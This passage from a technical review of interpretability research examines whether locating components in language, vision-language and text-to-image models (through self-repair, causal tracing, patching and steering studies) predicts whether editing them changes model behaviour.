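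Self-repair occurs when a later component does more because an experimenter has disabled an earlier one. Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier seen attention heads that do this, called backup heads, in GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter text-only model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They computed each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer. Then they replaced that layer's output at the last token with its output from other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

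For most layers and prompts, removing a layer lowered the top answer's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution, although the drop should be at least that large because the removal can also disrupt later layers. In one example, after the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP sublayers, which often lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together account for the recovery of about 70% mentioned earlier.

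Only the first response involves a backup. If a layer adds 10 and a later MLP normally cancels 4 of that, removing the layer lowers the total by only 6, even though no other component has taken over its function.

Kevin Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model was trained without dropout. They suggest that components may sometimes fail during training even without it, which would reward robustness, but they did not test this.

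Layers also counteract each other in runs without any intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compares what neighboring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of text-only models, a layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two contributions. Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and removing the contribution sometimes made the next layer add part of it back.

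The next layer canceled some directions almost completely and strengthened others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this selective reversal could explain why steering often needs very large changes, though they did not test the idea. The five model families they studied include Llama 3 and Qwen2. Many VLMs use language models from these lines, so an edit to a VLM could weaken in the same way.

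### Overlapping components in five VLMs

Liu and colleagues looked for overlap among the components involved in object hallucination. They asked each of five VLMs 1,000 questions about whether an object was in a picture. When the object was absent, it was one that often appears alongside the objects shown. They added noise to the visual tokens, restored each attention and MLP sublayer in turn, and compared the effects on questions the model had answered correctly with those on questions where it had hallucinated.

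In each model, 26 to 48 components had clearly different effects depending on whether the model was right or wrong. "Grounding" components had a larger effect when the model was right and were mostly in the middle and late layers. "Hallucination" components had a larger effect when it was wrong and clustered in early layers and at the two ends of the network.

The researchers then restored each group as a whole on 400 questions. The size of the joint effect averaged 0.32 times the sum of the sizes of the individual effects, and ranged from 0.07 to 0.69 times that sum. For heads A and B above, this ratio would be 10/17, or 0.59. Liu and colleagues conclude that the components in each group are strongly redundant.

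A low ratio can also arise without redundancy. If two independent components have effects of +3 and −2, their joint effect is 1 but their absolute values add up to 5, so the ratio is 0.2. Mixed signs were common in these groups. Even on correct answers, only 61–83% of the individual effects of grounding components were positive. The ratio also falls when one component feeds another, because restoring the first partly restores the second's output.

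A suppression test gives some separate support for redundancy. On 100 questions, halving the output of every grounding component changed accuracy by at most two percentage points in any model, while setting the outputs to zero reduced accuracy to chance. Overlapping copies of the visual evidence would explain these results, but so would a lead for the correct answer large enough to survive the halving.

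#### A sign flip that the score makes likely

In all five models, restoring a grounding component had a positive average effect on correct answers (+0.13 to +1.59) and a negative average effect on hallucinated answers (−1.08 to −0.07). Liu and colleagues infer that these components carry the model's priors instead of the visual evidence when the model hallucinates.

The score would probably change sign anyway, because it measures movement toward the right answer, and the restored states come from the model's ordinary run, which ended in the wrong answer on these questions. If the logit difference was −2 in that run and 0 in the noisy run, any component that helps to reproduce the ordinary run will score below zero, whether it distorted the evidence or only passed on a distortion from an earlier layer.

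#### What suppression changed

To test whether the hallucination components control the answer, the researchers reduced the components' output to a half or a quarter of its normal level. They reported the false "yes" rates in the table. The correct "yes" rates are calculated here from their accuracy figures, assuming equal numbers of present and absent objects, as in the samples for which they give full counts.

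| Model | Components scaled | False "yes", before and after | Correct "yes", before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12 | 8.4% → 4.0% | 84.8% → 78.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 10 | 5.0% → 3.0% | 82.0% → 80.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 20 | 18.4% → 4.4% | 88.0% → 73.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 6 | 15.6% → 5.6% | 92.4% → 78.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | 16 | 15.5% → 9.0% | 91.5% → 84.5% |

The 76% reduction mentioned earlier was in Llama-3.2-Vision. Its accuracy fell only slightly because the model invented fewer objects but missed more real ones. In every model, suppression made "yes" less likely whether or not the object was there, so it did not clearly improve the use of visual evidence.

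The published percentages for Qwen3-VL, Llama-3.2-Vision and InternVL3-8B also match a sample of 500 questions, not the 400 that the researchers set aside for testing. The results may therefore include the 100 questions used to choose the settings, which could slightly inflate the gains.

As a control, Liu and colleagues scaled down the same number of randomly chosen components in three of the models. Hallucination rose by 0.7 to 7.2 percentage points instead of falling, so the choice of components mattered. The type of intervention also mattered, since removing the average difference between hallucinated and correct states at the hallucination components did not reduce hallucination in any of the three models tested.

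The effect transferred unevenly to AMBER, a benchmark that also covers attributes and relations between objects. Hallucinations about relations fell by 36–47% in three models. Hallucinations about attributes, such as an object's color, fell by 23% in Llama-3.2-Vision and 17% in InternVL3-8B, but little or not at all in the other three models. The correct answer to every AMBER question in this test was "no", so a model could score higher by answering "no" more often, without using the picture any better. But a uniform shift toward "no" should have helped with attributes too, so the shift seems to depend on the kind of question.

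Liu and colleagues suggest that attribute errors involve partly different circuits from errors about whether an object is present, though they did not search for those circuits directly. The components found with "Is there a strawberry?" may therefore be the wrong ones to edit for a question about a blue strawberry.

### Does location predict control?

The first strong negative result came from Hase and colleagues, who compared causal tracing with fact editing in GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters. For each of 652 facts that the model knew, they traced MLP outputs in windows of five layers, adding noise to the subject's name. They then used ROME, the editing method that Makelov and colleagues linked to subspace patching, to write a false fact into different layers.

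Edits did not work better at layers with strong tracing effects, although they should if tracing finds where a fact is stored. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, stronger tracing effects went with slightly worse edits (a correlation of −0.13).

Tracing had little variation to predict in this test, because ROME achieved over 96% of the maximum possible improvement at every tested layer except the last. Much of the 94.7% therefore probably reflects the last layer's poor results. But across four editing methods and five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, Hase and colleagues found that tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. It helped most when the editing task resembled tracing, with noise added to the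 subject and the original answer as the goal.

#### Successful edits at random heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked the reverse question of whether a successful edit is evidence for the location. They tested Alpaca-7B, a text-only model, on questions that people often answer with misconceptions. They used classifiers to find the 16 of 1,024 attention heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding the average difference between these heads' outputs for true and false answers made the model more truthful. Doing the same at 16 random heads worked much worse, which seemed to confirm the location.

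Wang and Veitch then replaced the average difference with an edit trained to favor truthful answers. The edit worked about as well at the 16 located heads as when it was trained on attention outputs throughout the model, but it often worked just as well at random heads. When they edited only one head at a time, 5 of 24 randomly chosen heads matched the result of editing throughout the model, and none of those 5 had distinguished true from false answers well in the original test.

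The first comparison favored the located heads partly because the researchers used the same activations to choose the heads and build the edit. Where the classifiers worked badly, the average difference was probably a poor direction too.

As described, each trained edit wrote only through the chosen heads but set its strength by reading the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so a "single-head" edit could use information from the other heads. The heads were also not all interchangeable, since 19 of the 24 did not match the full result. The experiment still shows that a successful edit, however precise, is weak evidence for a location unless the same kind of edit fails elsewhere.

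#### One intervention, five models

Language models sometimes get a plus or minus sign wrong partway through a calculation and then do the remaining steps correctly. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) used these errors to compare location and control in five openly available models. The problems were determinants of 4 × 4 matrices and integration by parts, with no pictures.

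The logit lens gave a similar location in every model. For 70–100% of the clear errors, depending on the model and task, the written sign's lead over its rival peaked in the last quarter of the network. The researchers then subtracted a "minus" direction at the late layers that contributed most to the sign. On new examples, this changed between 4% and 93% of mistaken minus signs, although the 93% is 13 of 14 cases. Subtracting a random direction of the same size changed 1 of 923.

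The next table combines the new examples with those used to develop the method.

| Model | Minus changed in wrong solutions: determinants | Integration | Minus changed in correct solutions: determinants | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 54% | 59% | 37% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% | 76% | 63% | 75% |
| Phi-4-14B | 3% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 81% | 95% | 100% |
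| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28% | 37% | 42% | 0% |

The intervention evidently removes minus signs whether or not they are correct. In Llama, it spoiled nearly all the correct ones. A researcher who tested it only on wrong solutions would have concluded that it corrects mistakes.

Redundancy helps explain why single layers looked unimportant. Removing the sign direction from one layer usually had almost no effect. Removing it from five layers together cut the wrong sign's lead in Llama by 4.25 logits on determinants and 7.09 on integration, more than any of 40 random sets of five layers. In Phi, the wrong sign had a median lead of 17.8 logits on determinants, and removing the contributions of the 15 most important layers lowered the lead by only 1.34. The large lead plausibly explains why Phi resisted steering, but it is less clear that the researchers had found what produced the lead.

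Agarwal and colleagues also propose that layers which always push toward minus are easier to steer than layers which amplify whichever sign the model has already chosen. Their own results fit this poorly, because Llama, their clearest amplifier, was easier to steer than Qwen, their clearest case of a fixed push toward minus. Corrections between neighboring layers do not explain Phi's resistance to steering either, because Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in the Phi models.

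The title's claim holds for the kind of location this study measured, but the measure was coarse. Correct signs usually peaked late too, as did the signs in simple subtractions in four of the five models. A measure that gives nearly the same result for every model cannot predict differences between them. A more detailed measure, including how large the lead is and how many layers maintain it, might have predicted the outcome better. The researchers did predict Phi's resistance before scoring the new examples.

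### When a location helped in VLMs

Patching led to a useful intervention in *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed six VLMs pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower in a desert. They asked each question twice, telling the model once to consider only the image and once to ignore it. A pair counted as correct only if the model preferred the right answer both times. Before the intervention, the models got an average of 14.7% of pairs right.

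The models succeeded too rarely for patching, so Li and colleagues first fine-tuned them, which raised the average to 52.7%. Patching attention outputs at the answer position in a band of middle-to-late layers shifted the models' choice between the picture and prior knowledge. At the last of these layers, they learned a single direction in the residual stream. Setting the state's value along this direction to one constant made the models favor the picture, and setting it to another made them favor prior knowledge.

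They then used this direction in the original models, without the fine-tuned weights or either instruction, and average pair accuracy rose to 37.7%. This is a much clearer success than steering in the recolored-object study, which gained a few percentage points, although the two measures differ. The researchers had tuned the constants on questions about places and times, and the average also covers color, count, size and weight.

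A random direction scored 5.9%, which may mean only that it was weak. Without an instruction, a direction that did nothing would produce the same answer twice and fail every pair. Li and colleagues instead interpret a score below the original 14.7% as a sign of disruption.

The experiment compares a learned direction with a random one at the same layer. It lacks Wang and Veitch's control, which is a comparison with directions learned at other layers. The result therefore shows that patching found a layer where intervening works, but not that intervening works better there than at other layers.

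#### Facts that change only with the picture

An edit can also work for one kind of input and fail for another. In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited facts about people and objects in three VLMs. After some edits, the models gave the new answer when a question came with a picture but the old answer when it came as text alone.

To find out why, the researchers ranked MLP neurons by their direct contribution to the answer's logit at the last token for a text question that named the subject, a picture with a question about "the person in the image", and a picture with a question that also gave the name. In InstructBLIP, the top 50 neurons for the text question and for the picture without the name had an overlap of only 0.018, where 1 means identical sets, and the top 1,000 had an overlap of 0.022. The two sets found with a picture had an overlap of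 about 0.93.

Fu and colleagues conclude that the same fact has separate pathways for text and pictures. They therefore edit both sets of neurons, training one with pictures and the other with text alone, and report more consistent answers than with earlier methods. Editing both sets is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for separate storage is weaker. Adding the name to a question with a picture hardly changed which neurons contributed most, so the presence of visual tokens may determine the set. Repeating the named question with an unrelated picture would test this.

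The success of the two-part edit does not show that the located neurons are the right place to intervene either, because training on both kinds of question could explain it. Training randomly chosen neurons on the same questions would show how much the choice of neurons contributes.

#### Text-to-image models

In the text-to-image models Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, causal tracing pointed to a single decisive state in the text encoder. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) found no such state in two newer models, SD-XL and DeepFloyd. In DeepFloyd, tracing found no strong state in the image-generating network either.

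The researchers replaced tracing with a more direct search. Cross-attention layers bring the prompt into the image-generating network, and normally all receive the same text. In this search, a few neighboring layers received a different prompt, such as "a house in the style of a painting" instead of "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If Van Gogh's style disappeared, those layers controlled it. In SD-XL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, groups of three to five were enough to control style, objects or facts.

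This search selects layers for their control over the picture, so success with a changed prompt is guaranteed by the selection. Editing the layers' weights is a more independent test. In the Stable Diffusion models and SD-XL, editing the weights of the selected layers removed artistic styles and updated facts, and worked better than editing every cross-attention layer.

In DeepFloyd, the search also found controlling layers, though they varied with the prompt. Pictures of the British monarch depended on layers starting at 6, and pictures of the US president on layers starting at 12. Weight edits at these layers failed, which Basu and colleagues attribute to the text encoder. The edit changes how the layers respond to the last token of the subject's name, but DeepFloyd's encoder lets tokens attend in both directions, so later tokens also carry information about the subject. If this explanation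 is correct, the search found the right layers but the edit covered too few tokens. Editing every relevant token would test this.

### Can a location be right if editing there fails?

Hase and colleagues argue that an edit can succeed at a layer where tracing does not locate the fact. Tracing identifies where information about a fact is present while the model answers, but an edit's success depends on where a change would alter the answer. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do. An edit could then override the stored fact from a layer that played no part in the original answer.

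This is a good defense of tracing, but refusing to count failed edits as evidence against a location also means that an edit's success alone can't support one. Many localization studies have used successful edits as their main confirmation, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments may add no evidence.

Whether an edit fairly tests a claim about a component depends on how much of the rest of the model the claim covers. If head A determines the color, removing it should change the answer. In the two-head example, the model still answers "blue" without A, so that claim is wrong. If A and B both signal the color and later layers use the stronger signal, removing A alone should leave the answer unchanged, while removing both should have a much larger effect. The failed edit therefore supports this second claim, even though the second claim also places part of the mechanism in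 A.

After a failed edit, researchers can still defend a location by identifying what compensated for the change and testing that too. Without such a test, they could blame almost any failure on redundancy. In Phi, for example, removing the 15 most important layers left more than 90% of the wrong sign's typical lead, so anyone who credits backups would have to identify where the remaining lead came from.

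McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an answer is the one that acts in the intact model or the ones that take over after its removal. The choice depends on why someone wants to locate it. An auditor who wants to know how the model reached "blue" for this picture should name A, since B's signal made no difference in that run, but an engineer who wants to stop the model from answering "blue" has to change both A and B.
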